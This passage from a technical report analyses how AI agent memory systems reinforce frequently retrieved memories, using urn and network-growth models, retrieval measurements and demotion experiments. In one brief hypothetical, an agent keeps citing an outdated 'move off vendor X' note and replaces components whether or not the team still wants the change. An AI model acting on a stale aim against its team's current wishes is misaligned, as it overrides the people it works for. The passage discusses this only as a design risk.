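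An agent can also downvote an outdated memory and store a corrected one, according to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) explains that when a user asks Copilot to forget something, Copilot downvotes the memory where voting is available and directs the user to the place to delete it. Neither page describes how a downvote affects loading or expiry.

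Judging by what OpenAI has published, ChatGPT doesn't belong with these products. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* mentions "automatic prioritization" as a possible control for saved memories but gives no rule for it. In June 2026 the company introduced a new memory system called dreaming, which is unrelated to OpenClaw's feature of the same name. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that rewrites memories over time to keep them from going stale, for example by changing a planned trip to Singapore into a past one. It doesn't mention a use count.

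### Search hits and citations as evidence of use

Smaller projects use other criteria for what counts as using a memory. A memory add-on by the developer alphaonedev extends a memory's expiry whenever a search returns it, by a day for medium-term memories. A coding agent documented on pkg.go.dev, a site for Go-language software, counts each time it reads a memory file and uses the count to rank memories for consolidation.

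| System | What counts as use | What use affects |
|---|---|---|
| alphaonedev's add-on | A search or direct lookup returns the memory | Expiry |
| OpenClaw | A search returns the note | Promotion to the long-term file |
| Agent on pkg.go.dev | The agent reads the file | Rank in consolidation |
| Codex | The model cites the memory in its reply | Rank in consolidation, and expiry |
| Copilot | The agent checks the memory and uses it | Expiry, and loading in the January 2026 design |

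Suppose searches return the vendor X note ten times in one month, and the model relies on it in two of those tasks but cites it in only one. A system that counts search hits records ten uses, including eight occasions when the note was irrelevant. A system that counts citations records one use and misses the other task in which the note affected the work.

Overcounting is the more serious error for anyone worried about early memories dominating, because a note that ranks well for poor reasons keeps collecting hits. MemX's search count also allows this. OpenClaw limits it by requiring good matches from several queries, and its documentation describes recalls as a signal for promotion, not for ranking later searches. The alphaonedev add-on keeps a memory longer after any hit. When a system counts citations instead, a note gains nothing from being retrieved unless the model cites it.

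Citations depend on the model accurately reporting what it used, and a summary that is always in the prompt could influence an answer without the model opening or citing a file. A model can also cite a memory that misled it. An aim might do particularly well under this rule, because the agent could cite the vendor X note each time it replaces a component, whether or not the team still wants the change. A search-hit count would treat that note the same as one the agent retrieved just as often but ignored.

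None of these products' published rules use outcome feedback. Copilot's check comes closest, but it tests whether a memory is accurate, not whether the work turned out well. When GitHub tested the memory feature as a whole, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests (proposed code changes) with memory on and 83% with it off. That is good evidence for having a memory store, but it doesn't isolate the effect of renewing memories that the agent uses.

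OpenAI, GitHub and the OpenClaw project don't appear to have published logs showing how often their agents retrieve or cite each memory, so it is unknown whether a few early notes account for a large share of use in any of these products. Codex keeps its use counts in a local database on users' machines, and OpenClaw also stores its recall records locally. OpenClaw's `promote-explain` command breaks down a single note's score. Researchers could use volunteers' files to measure how concentrated use is, although Codex's counts would cover whole sessions instead of individual notes.

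## What mathematical models of reinforcement predict

Without retrieval logs from deployed agents, mathematics is the best guide to where a reinforcement rule leads in the long run. Mathematicians have studied self-reinforcing draws since the 1920s, usually by imagining coloured balls in an urn. Economists later applied the same models to competing technologies, and physicists applied them to citations and web links. A version for agent memory needs one formula. Suppose the agent retrieves one memory at a time and picks memory i with a probability proportional to

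f_i × (1 + n_i)^g

where f is the memory's relevance, n is the number of times the agent has already retrieved it, and g is the strength of reinforcement. At g = 0 past retrievals make no difference. At g = 1 a memory with nine past retrievals is ten times as likely to come up as an equally relevant one with none. At g = 0.5 it is about three times as likely, and at g = 2 a hundred times. The 1 in the formula gives memories that the agent has never retrieved some chance.

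### Equally relevant memories

If two memories are equally relevant and g = 1, each is equally likely to be retrieved first. The retrieved memory then has a weight of 2 against 1, so it has a two-in-three chance of being retrieved next. This is Pólya's urn, in which somebody draws a ball at random and returns it with one more of the same colour. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) reports that each colour's share of the urn settles at a random value, and that if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Half of all two-memory stores would therefore end up giving one memory more than three-quarters of the retrievals, and two agents with identical stores could end up retrieving different memories most often.

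With ten equally relevant memories, the final shares are distributed like the pieces of a stick broken at nine random points. Schlemm (2014), in *Limiting distribution of the maximal distance between random points on a circle*, quotes the formula for the average size of each piece. The largest share averages (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/10)/10, or about 29%. The next two average 19% and 14%, and the smallest averages 1%. The average Gini coefficient is 0.45.

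In this urn, a memory's expected share of future retrievals equals its current share of the total weight. If the vendor X note has been retrieved nine times when a developer records an equally relevant rival, the weights are 10 and 1. The older note's expected share of all later retrievals is then 10/11, or 91%, and the rival has about a one in a thousand chance of ending up with the larger share.

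A retrieval log can't show that this has happened. Franchini (2025) notes in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* that the two-colour urn produces exactly the same sequences as a process without reinforcement, in which chance fixes each colour's probability once, at the start. A log from a reinforcing store at g = 1 therefore looks the same as a log from a read-only store in which one memory suits more requests.

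### Weaker and stronger reinforcement

A memory's lead in retrievals shrinks when g is below 1 and grows when g is above 1. For example, suppose one of two equally relevant memories has received 60% of a large number of retrievals. Its chance of receiving the next one is 55% at g = 0.5, 60% at g = 1 and 69% at g = 2.

When g is below 1, equally relevant memories eventually get equal shares of retrievals, even if they start with very unequal ones, but this can take very long. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) reviews the known rates. For g below 0.5, the gap between shares shrinks about as fast as ordinary sampling noise averages out. For g above 0.5, it shrinks in proportion to N^(g − 1), where N is the total number of retrievals. Halving the gap takes 16 times as many retrievals at g = 0.75 and about a thousand times as many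 at g = 0.9. An agent with a few thousand retrievals at g = 0.9 would therefore behave much like Pólya's urn.

When g is above 1, one memory eventually receives every retrieval. One way to see why is to give each memory its own timer, with an average wait of 1/(1 + n)^g for its next retrieval after n retrievals. At g = 1 the waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to infinity. At g = 2 they are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to only 1.64. A memory can therefore be retrieved infinitely many times in a finite time, and once this happens to one memory, the others have only the few retrievals they had received by then. With two equally relevant memories at g = 2, the agent has a 54% chance of never retrieving one of them.

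### When one memory is more relevant

Reinforcement below g = 1 doesn't preserve early luck, but it does widen differences in relevance. Once the shares have settled, each memory's share s must equal its chance of being next, so s is proportional to f × s^g. Solving for s gives

share proportional to f^(1/(1 − g))

A memory with twice the relevance f of another gets twice the retrievals at g = 0, four times as many at g = 0.5 and about a thousand times as many at g = 0.9. This amplification helps if f reflects usefulness. But in most agents f mainly reflects similarity of wording, and at g = 0.9 a note that matches typical requests 10% better gets 2.6 times the retrievals.

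At g = 1, the most relevant memory eventually receives nearly all the retrievals. Gottfried and Grosskinsky prove that this happens with certainty, whatever the starting counts, so a less relevant early memory can't dominate permanently. The table shows how many retrievals a more relevant new note, starting from zero, needs to draw level with the vendor X note, which already has nine. The figures are based on average growth and ignore random variation.

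| Strength of reinforcement | Vendor X note 90% as relevant as the new one | Vendor X note half as relevant |
|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | 90 | 18 |
| g = 0.5 | about 510 | 27 |
| g = 1 | about 10 billion | 99 |
| g = 1.5 | probably never | probably never |

At 100 retrievals a day, retrieving each note ten billion times would take more than half a million years. For any real agent, a lead of nine retrievals at g = 1 is permanent unless the newer note is much more relevant.

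Above g = 1, the less relevant memory can keep its lead even in theory. According to Gottfried and Grosskinsky, once the counts are large, the memory with the largest value of f × n^(g − 1) is likely to win. A memory half as relevant as its rival therefore needs more than twice the rival's count to be the likely winner at g = 2, and more than four times the count at g = 1.5.

### When the software sorts instead of drawing lots

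Most agents add up a score for each memory and return the highest, so a memory that is slightly ahead is returned every time. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) analyses this kind of choice for buyers who pick the technology with the highest payoff, when each purchase raises the payoff for later buyers. If all buyers have the same preferences and the first picks technology A, A becomes even more attractive to the second, and nobody ever buys B.

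An agent that always receives the same kind of request is in the same position. If two notes match that request equally well, the one retrieved first gets all later retrievals, even if the bonus is only one-millionth per retrieval. The bonus also accumulates. At 0.001 per retrieval, a note retrieved 300 times is 0.3 ahead, and a new note must match the request better by that amount to be retrieved.

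Varied requests delay one note's dominance but don't necessarily prevent it. Suppose half of the requests suit the vendor X note better, by a score of 0.19, and the other half suit the storage-wrapper note better by the same margin. Each retrieval adds 0.02 to a note's score. At first, every request retrieves its better match. But once one note is ten retrievals ahead, its bonus of 0.20 exceeds the margin and it ranks first for both kinds of request. The other note is no longer retrieved, so it can't catch up. This is lock-in in the full sense, because half of the requests now retrieve the note that suits them less.

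*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical appendix on the same model, treats the lead as a random walk between two barriers and shows that the walk is certain to reach one of them. In the example, reaching a barrier takes 100 requests on average, and a note with a head start of five retrievals has a 75% chance of locking in.

Relevance usually varies more smoothly than this, and then sorting has the same effect as drawing lots with some value of g. Suppose each note's relevance varies from request to request around its own average, following a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail, and let s measure how widely it spreads. A standard result from the theory of choice says that a note's chance of coming first is then proportional to exp(average score/s). If the software adds a bonus of c × ln(1 + n), that chance is proportional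 to (1 + n)^(c/s). The strength of reinforcement is therefore

g = c/s

A small bonus can therefore have a large effect. With c = 0.02, g is 0.25 if relevance varies with s = 0.08, but g is 2 if requests are so alike that s = 0.01. The same software could be harmless for an assistant that handles varied questions but cause lock-in for an agent that runs one routine job every night.

How the bonus grows with each retrieval matters more than its size. If the software adds a fixed amount per retrieval, as in the example with two notes, each extra retrieval multiplies a note's odds by the same factor. This is exponential reinforcement, which is stronger than any power g, so one memory always ends up getting every retrieval. Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that under exponential reinforcement, when counts are already large, the winner depends on the counts and hardly at all on relevance. Capping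 the total bonus limits this effect. With a cap of 0.05, no count can outweigh a relevance gap larger than 0.05.

*Preferential attachment with choice* (2014) models a growing network in which each new node draws r candidates at random, favouring those with many links, and connects to the best-connected one. The paper confirms that the number of links per node roughly follows a power law when r is 2, and finds "condensation-like behaviour" when r is larger. *Preferential attachment with choice based edge-step* (2023) describes condensation as a single node holding a fixed fraction of all links, however large the network grows. An agent that shortlists several memories partly by popularity and then picks the most popular would follow much the same process.

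### A store that keeps growing

All these results assume a fixed set of memories, but real agents keep writing new ones. The corresponding model for a growing set is preferential attachment, the standard model of networks in which new links tend to go to nodes that already have many. In *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, Newman (2008) used Derek de Solla Price's earlier model of citations to work out what preferential attachment implies for papers published at different times.

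Suppose that at each step the agent writes one memory and then makes m retrievals, with equal relevance and g = 1. After t steps the store holds t memories and the agent has made m × t retrievals, so the weights 1 + n add up to (m + 1) × t. In the next step, a memory with weight w gains on average m × w/((m + 1) × t). A memory written at step t_i therefore has an expected weight of

(t/t_i)^(m/(m + 1))

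With one retrieval per new memory, the exponent is 1/2. At step 10,000, a memory from step 10 has an expected weight of about 32 and one from step 1,000 has about 3.2, so the older memory is ten times as likely to be retrieved next. With nine retrievals per new memory, the exponent is 0.9 and the ratio is about 63. A rate of nine is plausible, since an agent that returns five notes per search and writes a new note every two searches would make ten retrievals per new note.

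In the urn model, retrievals alone leave a group's expected share unchanged, so the oldest memories' share falls only because new ones dilute it. The first j of T memories have a combined share of about (j/T)^(1/(m + 1)). The table compares three strengths of reinforcement at step 10,000. The figures for g = 0.5 are approximate because they are based on average growth.

| | Chance of coming up next, memory from step 10 against one from step 1,000 | Share of retrievals going to the oldest 1% |
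|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | equal | 1% |
| g = 0.5, one retrieval per new memory | 1.9 to 1 | 2% |
| g = 0.5, nine retrievals per new memory | 2.6 to 1 | 4% |
| g = 1, one retrieval per new memory | 10 to 1 | 10% |
| g = 1, nine retrievals per new memory | about 63 to 1 | 63% |

Age matters little at g = 0.5 and a lot at g = 1, particularly when the agent reads much more than it writes. In the last row, the first memory gets nearly 40% of the retrievals, partly because the agent had nothing else to retrieve in the first step. With one retrieval per new memory, the memory from step 10 gets only 0.16% of retrievals, which is far more than later memories get but not enough to dominate the store.

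Older memories also have higher retrieval counts without any reinforcement. *Organization of Growing Random Networks* shows that when new links form regardless of popularity, a node's expected number of links still grows with the logarithm of its relative age. With one retrieval per new memory and g = 0, the memory from step 10 would have been retrieved about 6.9 times by step 10,000 and the one from step 1,000 about 2.3 times, because the first has been in the store longer. A test for an early advantage should therefore compare recent retrieval rates, not lifetime totals.

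A more relevant late memory can overtake an early one. At g = 1, the exponent of a memory's growth is proportional to its relevance. A memory written at step 1,000 that is twice as relevant as one from step 10 catches up at about step 100,000. If it is only 10% more relevant, it catches up at about step 10^23, which no agent will reach. *First to Market is not Everything* (2007) distinguishes this "fit-get-richer" behaviour from the first-mover advantage that arises when all nodes are equally fit. In *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks*, if fitness is distributed unevenly enough, the fittest node can hold a fixed fraction of all links regardless of the network's size. So even when a late memory overtakes earlier ones because it is more relevant, the store can end up highly concentrated.

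Citation data partly support the growth model. Among 2,407 physics papers on network theory that Newman examined, the first 10% had received an average of 101 citations each and the second 10% had received 26, close to what the model predicted. Papers on strange matter, a topic in particle physics, also fitted well, apart from a burst of citations to papers from around 1999 to 2001. But papers on adult neural stem cells showed no first-mover effect. Newman suggests this is because the topic was a branch of an established field, so its first papers had to compete with many older ones. By the same reasoning, a note from an agent's first week on a project would have a smaller head start if the store already held relevant notes from earlier projects.

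*Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (2018) is more critical of the basic model, reporting that older nodes in measured networks tend to have more links, but the correlation isn't strong and most new links don't necessarily go to old nodes. The ratios in the table are therefore better read as what pure g = 1 reinforcement would produce than as forecasts for a real store.

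### What removes the advantage of being early

Designers can weaken the loop by giving rarely used memories a larger baseline, replacing 1 + n with r + n. In Newman's version of the model, the growth exponent becomes m/(m + r). With one retrieval per new memory (m = 1) and r = 9, the memory from step 10 is only 1.6 times as likely to be retrieved as the one from step 1,000, compared with ten times as likely when r = 1. The advantage never disappears, because a fixed baseline matters less as retrieval counts grow.

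Exploration works differently because it takes up a constant fraction of retrievals. If the agent picks one of two equally relevant memories at random in 10% of retrievals and otherwise follows the g = 1 rule, the shares always end up equal. Pemantle gives a version of this result for a model called Friedman's urn, where the two colours tend towards equal shares even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other.

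The intuition is partly right, because the approach to equality can be extremely slow. Franchini gives the rate for urns of this kind. With 10% exploration, the total number of retrievals must grow about a thousandfold to halve an early gap. With 50%, it must grow fourfold. In the urn with 1,000 balls to one, the number of draws would have to grow by a factor of about 10^150. Exploration is also less effective in a growing store. With nine retrievals per new memory, 10% of them random, the 63-to-1 ratio falls only to about 42 to 1.

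Random exploration wastes many retrievals on memories that have already been tried enough. *MEMOIR* instead adds its bonus for rarely shown memories to each memory's score, then ranks memories by the total. Each retrieval shrinks a memory's bonus, but it can also raise the memory's importance weight if the memory's wording overlaps with the answer. Whether an early memory keeps its lead therefore depends on the balance between the bonus and the importance weight.

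If retrieval counts decay, a memory loses its lead once the agent stops retrieving it. For example, if only the last 30 retrievals count, those from the first month soon drop out. But a memory that the agent keeps retrieving maintains a high count. With ten equally relevant memories and g = 2, a memory that received all of the last 30 retrievals has a weight of 961, while the other nine have a combined weight of 9, so the chance that the next retrieval goes to one of them is less than 1%. Decay therefore makes dominance temporary, but it can still last a long time before chance or a change in the requests ends it.

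Ageing is more effective if the software measures it from when the agent wrote the memory rather than from the last retrieval. In a model described in *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a node's attractiveness falls with its age raised to a power ν, and heavily linked hubs disappear once ν exceeds 1. *The dynamics of power laws* (2017) also finds that ageing can cut off the long tail of highly linked nodes, although large differences in fitness can restore it. In *Decay of Relevance in Exponentially Growing Networks* (2018), equally fit nodes grow at comparable rates whenever they join. These models never reset a node's age, so their results don't carry over to designs with a recency refresh, which measure age from the last retrieval.

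Resetting a memory's recency score whenever the agent retrieves it gives early memories as a group no lasting advantage, because new memories start at the maximum score. But an agent that always picks the highest-scoring memories can keep retrieving the same ones over memories whose recency scores have decayed, including a better memory that didn't match any request soon after the agent wrote it.

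When queries cover varied topics, popular items dominate less than the urn models suggest. In *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues (2006) calculated that if search engines ranked the whole web by popularity, a page's traffic would grow with its number of incoming links raised to a power between 1.8 and 2.25. Because that power is well above 1, a few pages should take over. But in data on 28,164 websites, traffic grew less than proportionally with links. The researchers propose that this happens because each query matches only a small fraction of pages, so a page that is popular overall often has no popular competitors or doesn't match the query at all. When they simulated 4.5 million queries with realistic numbers of matches, the results reproduced the measured pattern.

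In an agent's store, a note that matches a tenth of requests can't appear in more than a tenth of searches, however high its count. When a project moves on to a new topic, the first notes about it don't have to compete with established ones. Within one topic, though, the earliest notes can still get ahead through reinforcement. Topic variety also offers less protection against broad notes. For example, "move the project off vendor X" might compete in requests about uploads, billing, backups and deployment.

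### Where real systems fit

Most agents have g = 0. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) describes Mem0 and LangMem, an open-source memory library, as retrieving memories by similarity search. *The Retriever Should Remember* (2026) notes that even systems that use a language model to score each candidate's relevance typically discard the scores after one use. The designs that do reinforce memories fall into several cases.

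| Rule | Closest case in the models | Lasting advantage for early memories |
|---|---|---|
| Recency refresh in *Generative Agents* and LangChain | Sorting with a limited bonus and no count | None over new memories |
| MemX's search | Sorting with a capped logarithmic bonus | Small, unless requests hardly vary |
| MemoryBank | g = 0 in search, but a count that affects survival | Only if other memories expire first |
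| Codex's consolidation | Sorting by an uncapped count | Only when there are more memories than places |
| OpenClaw's promotion | A threshold that a note needs to cross once | Yes, for notes that reach the long-term file |

The formula g = c/s gives a rough figure for MemX, which adds a frequency bonus of 0.005 × ln(1 + n) and gives similarity a weight of 0.45. If we assume that a memory's similarity varies from request to request with a standard deviation of 0.1, g is about 0.14. Early differences due to chance then average out quickly, and a memory with twice the relevance gets about 2.2 times the retrievals instead of twice. g would reach 1 if the standard deviation fell to about 0.014, as it might for an agent that receives nearly the same request every time. This estimate leaves out MemX's recency score, which has a larger effect on the ranking.

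In Codex, the count works like the fixed bonus per retrieval because a record's lead can grow without limit, but the ample places and the citation window usually keep that lead from becoming permanent. OpenClaw's promotion is not much like an urn, because later retrievals elsewhere in the store can't dilute a promoted note's position. A short run of early luck could therefore have a lasting effect even if reinforcement is weak.

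Real memory stores violate several of the models' assumptions. For example, searches usually return several different memories at once. If each search returns k memories, no memory can receive more than 1/k of all retrievals. At k = 5, complete lock-in would mean that five memories each receive 20% of retrievals. These percentages make the dominance look milder than it is, because the agent would still get the same five memories every time.

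The urn model also treats each retrieval as a separate draw, but an agent may work on storage for a week and retrieve the same note dozens of times. This repetition increases the effect of early luck. If each draw between two equally relevant memories decides the next ten retrievals instead of one, the chance that one memory ends up with more than 90% of retrievals rises from 20% to 81% at g = 1.

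Relevance isn't fixed either. When the team finishes moving away from vendor X, the note should match fewer requests, which could end a lead that the formulas treat as permanent. During the move, the note could match more requests, because the agent's own work generates more of them about vendor X. Agents also merge and rewrite notes, which can combine the counts of several memories or split one memory's count between two versions. Finally, mathematical limits describe endless sequences of draws, but a project may end after a few thousand, so how fast an early gap closes matters more than whether it eventually closes.

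A few memories can receive most of the retrievals even if no rule favours popular ones. Song and Cai found substantial concentration when agents moved through a network of states at random, and an even heavier tail when a language model chose the moves. Some states are easier to reach than others, just as some notes match more requests. A skewed distribution is therefore compatible with any value of g, including zero. To estimate g, a researcher would have to run the same tasks with and without the update on retrieval.

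## Measurements of how unevenly agents retrieve their memories

Song and Cai came closest to such a comparison. Their agents move between linked states in artificial worlds, store each move as a memory, and retrieve some of these memories to predict the next state. In one control experiment, the agents moved at random and only the retrieval method changed. The table gives results for a scale-free world, where a few states have far more links than the rest, and for a mixed world. "Top/median" is the number of times the agent accessed its most-accessed memory divided by the number for the median memory.

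| Retrieval method | Gini, scale-free | Top/median, scale-free | Gini, mixed | Top/median, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.350 | 5.25 | 0.292 | 3.18 |
| Recent memories | 0.584 | 17.25 | 0.358 | 3.88 |
| Matching state, no preference for frequent memories | 0.595 | 17.00 | 0.351 | 3.38 |
| Matching state, preferring frequent memories | 0.633 | 38.00 | 0.435 | 7.14 |

Use is uneven even without retrieval, because a random walk passes through well-connected states more often. Retrieval makes use more uneven, probably because each visit to a busy state also prompts a search for memories about it. Across the five kinds of world in this experiment, the Gini coefficient was 0.29 to 0.35 without retrieval and 0.44 to 0.63 with the method that favors frequent memories.

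Most of the concentration in the scale-free world doesn't depend on that preference. The two retrieval methods without it still produced 92% to 94% of the full Gini value. Those percentages slightly overstate their effect, because they include the Gini of 0.35 that existed before any retrieval. The two methods account for 83% to 87% of the increase from 0.350 to 0.633. In the mixed world they account for less than half of the increase, so the preference's contribution varies with the setting.

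The preference for frequent memories matters more for the single busiest memory. In the scale-free world, it raised the ratio of that memory's count to the median from about 17 to 38. This barely affects the Gini coefficient, which averages over every pair of memories, so the highest counts are also useful for judging whether one early note dominates. But each figure comes from a single run, and a maximum can vary a lot between runs. In a world where all states have similar numbers of links, preferring frequent memories gave the same ratio as retrieving recent ones, 12.9.

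This preference may not be retrieval reinforcement. If "frequent" means often visited, retrieving a memory never affects later retrievals, and the experiment shows only the effect of ranking by popularity.

Accesses were also much more concentrated in larger worlds. With random movement, the top tenth of memories received 46% of accesses in scale-free worlds of 100 states and 79% in those of 1,000. Where states had similar numbers of links, the shares were 40% and 79%. If the walks were equally long, part of this rise occurred because the same number of steps leaves more of a large world barely visited. Either way, a share measured in a small store doesn't show what is normal in a large one.

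### Heavy tails

In a second set of runs, a language model chose the moves. Song and Cai tested whether visits to states followed a truncated power law, in which the number of states with n visits falls roughly as n^(−α) and then faster at high counts. A fit passed if at least 10% of artificial data sets drawn from the fitted curve matched it worse than the real data did. Three kinds of world passed, and the one with similar numbers of links narrowly failed. In the scale-free world, α was stable over three runs, at 2.35, 2.41 and 2.39, but the third run also narrowly failed the test, at 8%.

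With random movement, none of the 54 combinations of world and size fitted a power law. That test used a pure power law, while the language model's visits were fitted with a truncated one. The truncated version has an extra parameter that makes it easier to fit, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. The language model's visits were also compared with a log-normal curve, whose tail is usually thinner. The truncated power law fitted clearly better than the log-normal in the scale-free world, but only slightly better in two of the others.

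These exponents could come from reinforcement or from the pattern of links in each world, and the exponents alone aren't enough to tell which. In the growing-store model with g = 1 and m retrievals per new memory, the exponent is 2 + 1/m, which lies between 2 and 3 for any m above 1. All four kinds of world gave exponents in that range. But a long random walk visits each state in proportion to its number of links, so a world with a heavy-tailed pattern of links can produce heavy-tailed visits without reinforcement.

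A heavier tail doesn't necessarily mean that accesses are more concentrated. The most accessed tenth of memories received 43.8% of accesses when the language model chose the moves and 47.7% when the agent moved at random.

Song and Cai were concerned about neglected states, so they measured prediction errors on the half of states with the fewest visits. An agent with its full history in every prompt got all of these predictions wrong, so a lack of retrieval can't fully explain the errors. The agent also has little evidence about states it rarely visits. In another test, with prompts of nearly equal length, the error rate on these states was 80.5% when highly ranked memories got the most room, 86.1% when all memories got equal room and 91.7% when this order was reversed. Giving somewhat more room to highly ranked memories evidently helped even on rarely visited states.

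These results apply only loosely to the vendor X note. The tail tests counted visits to states, whereas how often a note is retrieved depends on what people ask the agent to do. The study's more realistic benchmarks, on household tasks and long conversations, tested a method for shortening prompts, not how use was distributed across memories. The stored moves were records of what happened and included no aims, and the study did not compare early records with late ones.

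### Hubs in similarity search

Similarity search can return some items much more often than others because of the geometry of the vectors alone. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, counted how often each point in a data set appears among the k nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is always k, but as the number of dimensions grows, a few points, called hubs, have far higher counts than the rest. With 10,000 random points and k = 5, the skewness of the counts (0 for a symmetrical distribution) rose from 0.12 in 3 dimensions to 1.5 in 20 and 5.4 in 100. Skewness also tended to rise with dimension across 50 real data sets, some of them text. Current embedding models commonly use several hundred dimensions or more.

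*HypRAG* (2026) attributes hubs to texts near the centre of the embedding distribution, which are fairly close to everything else. It compares three embedding model variants on 100,000 web passages and 6,980 search queries, with ten results per query. Depending on the variant, 61.6%, 74.3% or 97.5% of the passages never came up. If the 69,800 results had fallen on passages at random, about 50% of the passages would still never have come up, so the best variant is not far from chance but the worst is.

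*When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) measured hubs among 100,000 documents on finance, medicine and science, using BGE-large, a widely used embedding model. The typical document in the most-retrieved 1% came up in 0.11% of test queries, 11 times the average rate. Random variation alone would put the top 1% at roughly four times the average, so chance may account for about a third of the excess. These hubs are far from dominating a collection this large, but if the same ratio held in a store of 300 notes with five results per search, a typical hub would appear in about 18% of searches.

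Pathak and Sharma found that an overview passage scored higher on their hub measure than a random document only 52% of the time, which suggests that broadly worded notes are not much more likely than others to be hubs. *SkillSight* (2026), which studies searches over skills (stored instructions that agents reuse), gives more reason for concern. It found that part of the similarity score comes from an explanatory style that skill documents share, which can rank the wrong document above the right one. An agent's notes are all in one model's style and format, so they probably resemble skill documents more than they resemble overview passages from mixed sources.

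Some notes, like the build command, suit many requests, so hubs aren't necessarily a fault. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) observes that researchers have concentrated on reducing hubs and paid little attention to whether they are always a nuisance.

A note's vector doesn't change with age. If the vendor X note happens to be a hub, it could be the most retrieved note in week 1 and still be in week 30, and the retrieval log would look like lock-in even though nothing had reinforced the note. Reinforcement could then widen its lead. In the model that draws memories by lot, a memory that comes up 11 times as often as another at g = 0 comes up 121 times as often at g = 0.5.

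### Retrieval records from working agents

*Remembering Is Not Enough* (Hao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful baseline because using a memory never raises its rank in the paper's system. Teams of language-model agents answered trivia questions, wrote code and solved planning puzzles. The software searched by similarity for lessons from earlier tasks, and a model then chose at most one for each team member. Across twelve combinations of team and task type, the most-used 10% of memories accounted for 21% to 62% of retrievals.

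How much of that is surprising? Suppose a store grows steadily and every retrieval picks at random from the memories present at the time. The expected share of lifetime retrievals that goes to the oldest tenth is then

0.1 × (1 + ln 10) = 0.33

The Gini coefficient in this case is 0.5. The most retrieved tenth of lessons can therefore account for a third of retrievals without reinforcement or differences in relevance. The highest measured share is nearly twice that, which must reflect another factor, such as differences in how many tasks each lesson suits.

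The variety of tasks also affected how many memories went unused. The teams retrieved more than 90% of their memories at least once on coding problems, but only 40% to 63% on one set of trivia questions, where their stores were much larger.

Hao and colleagues also recorded the age of each memory at retrieval. The median age was between 4.2% and 15.8% of the length of the task sequence. Random choice from a steadily growing store would give about 19%, so these agents favoured newer memories. This may be because similar tasks came close together. The software also withdraws memories that prove harmful or useless in tests, and by the end it had withdrawn between 11% and 67% of each store. In such a system, a reinforcing rule would have to overcome the preference for newer memories before early ones could dominate.

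The records contain a hint of a different feedback loop, in which much-used memories get more repairs and may be retrieved more as a result. Memories that the software had rewritten took 1.2 to 4.3 times their proportional share of retrievals. These counts include uses before the rewriting, so they don't show that better wording led to more use. Heavy use could instead have led to the rewriting, since the software mostly discovers faults in memories that the agents use.

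A second set of records comes from *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which describes agents that played 25 puzzle games, each with its own store. Before every turn, the software automatically added a few memories to the prompt without changing their activation scores, so that automatic recall wouldn't reinforce itself. Only the agent's deliberate searches raised the scores. Even so, only 632 of 3,262 memories (19%) were ever added automatically. Reinforcement from deliberate searches can still affect which memories are added automatically, because both use the same ranking.

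Other parts of the ranking clearly contributed. The agents rated 61% of their memories as highly important when they wrote them, but these memories made up 87% of automatic appearances and 91% of deliberate search results. Records of recent attempts made up 10% of the memories but 24% of automatic appearances. An importance rating can therefore give a note an advantage before it has any history of use. If the agent rated "move the project off vendor X" as critical in the first week, the note could stay ahead of later ones for that reason alone.

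### Separating lock-in from concentration

Retrieval can be uneven even without reinforcement, because of time in the store, the mix of requests, the geometry of the vectors and importance ratings. Estimating each of these effects separately would be laborious. A researcher can account for all of them by comparing runs with and without the update on retrieval, provided that both runs handle the same requests and add the same memories at the same points. The difference in unevenness, averaged over several runs to reduce the effect of chance, is what reinforcement added.

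That still measures only concentration. Lock-in also depends on whether the most retrieved memories are relevant enough to justify their lead, which a single log can't show. Repeated runs can help, because without reinforcement the notes relevant to the most requests should lead each time, whereas with strong reinforcement the leader among equally relevant notes would vary between runs and would tend to change with the order in which they were written. The stable exponents in Song and Cai's three scale-free runs don't show whether there is lock-in, since the same distribution can arise with different memories at the top.

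A researcher could check whether a neglected note would have worked as well as the early note retrieved instead by adapting a test that Hao and colleagues use to evaluate memories. They run a task once with a single memory and once with none, and take the difference in score as the memory's effect. Doing this for both notes over a range of tasks would show whether the early note's more frequent retrieval was justified. The method requires tasks that software can rerun and score, such as coding problems with automated tests. It would work for a note on how to upload photos, but less well for a note that states an aim, such as the one about vendor X.

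## Experiments that change the feedback between retrieval and ranking

No published experiment appears to have run the same tasks with and without a recency refresh or a use count. The closest experiments change a memory's score in other ways after it is retrieved. One lowers the score each time a search returns the memory. Others adjust it according to how the task turned out, or whether the answer repeats the memory's words. These experiments give some idea of how much past retrievals can affect later ones and what might keep early memories from dominating.

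### Demoting memories that come up often

Hu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents*, built the reverse of retrieval reinforcement. Their software, AMIE, keeps a count n for each memory and multiplies the memory's search score by

1 − λ · n/(n + κ)

where λ sets the largest possible reduction and κ sets how quickly a memory approaches it. In their most detailed tests λ was 0.5 and κ was 3, so a memory that searches have returned three times loses a quarter of its score, and no memory can lose more than half. If the vendor X note turned up in forty irrelevant searches, it would lose 47%. MemX's frequency factor would raise the same note's score.

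The simplest version of AMIE adds one to the count of every memory a search returns. Another version uses a trained language model to identify which returned memories are irrelevant to the request, and raises only their counts. Hu and colleagues added both versions to five memory systems and tested them on the benchmarks LoCoMo (long conversations between two people), GroupMem (workplace group chats) and MemBench (personal memories). The table gives some of the results. F1 measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in a reference answer.

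| Benchmark and memory system | No demotion | Demote every returned memory | Demote what the trained model rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, Mem0 (F1) | 9.98 | 12.85 | 12.44 |
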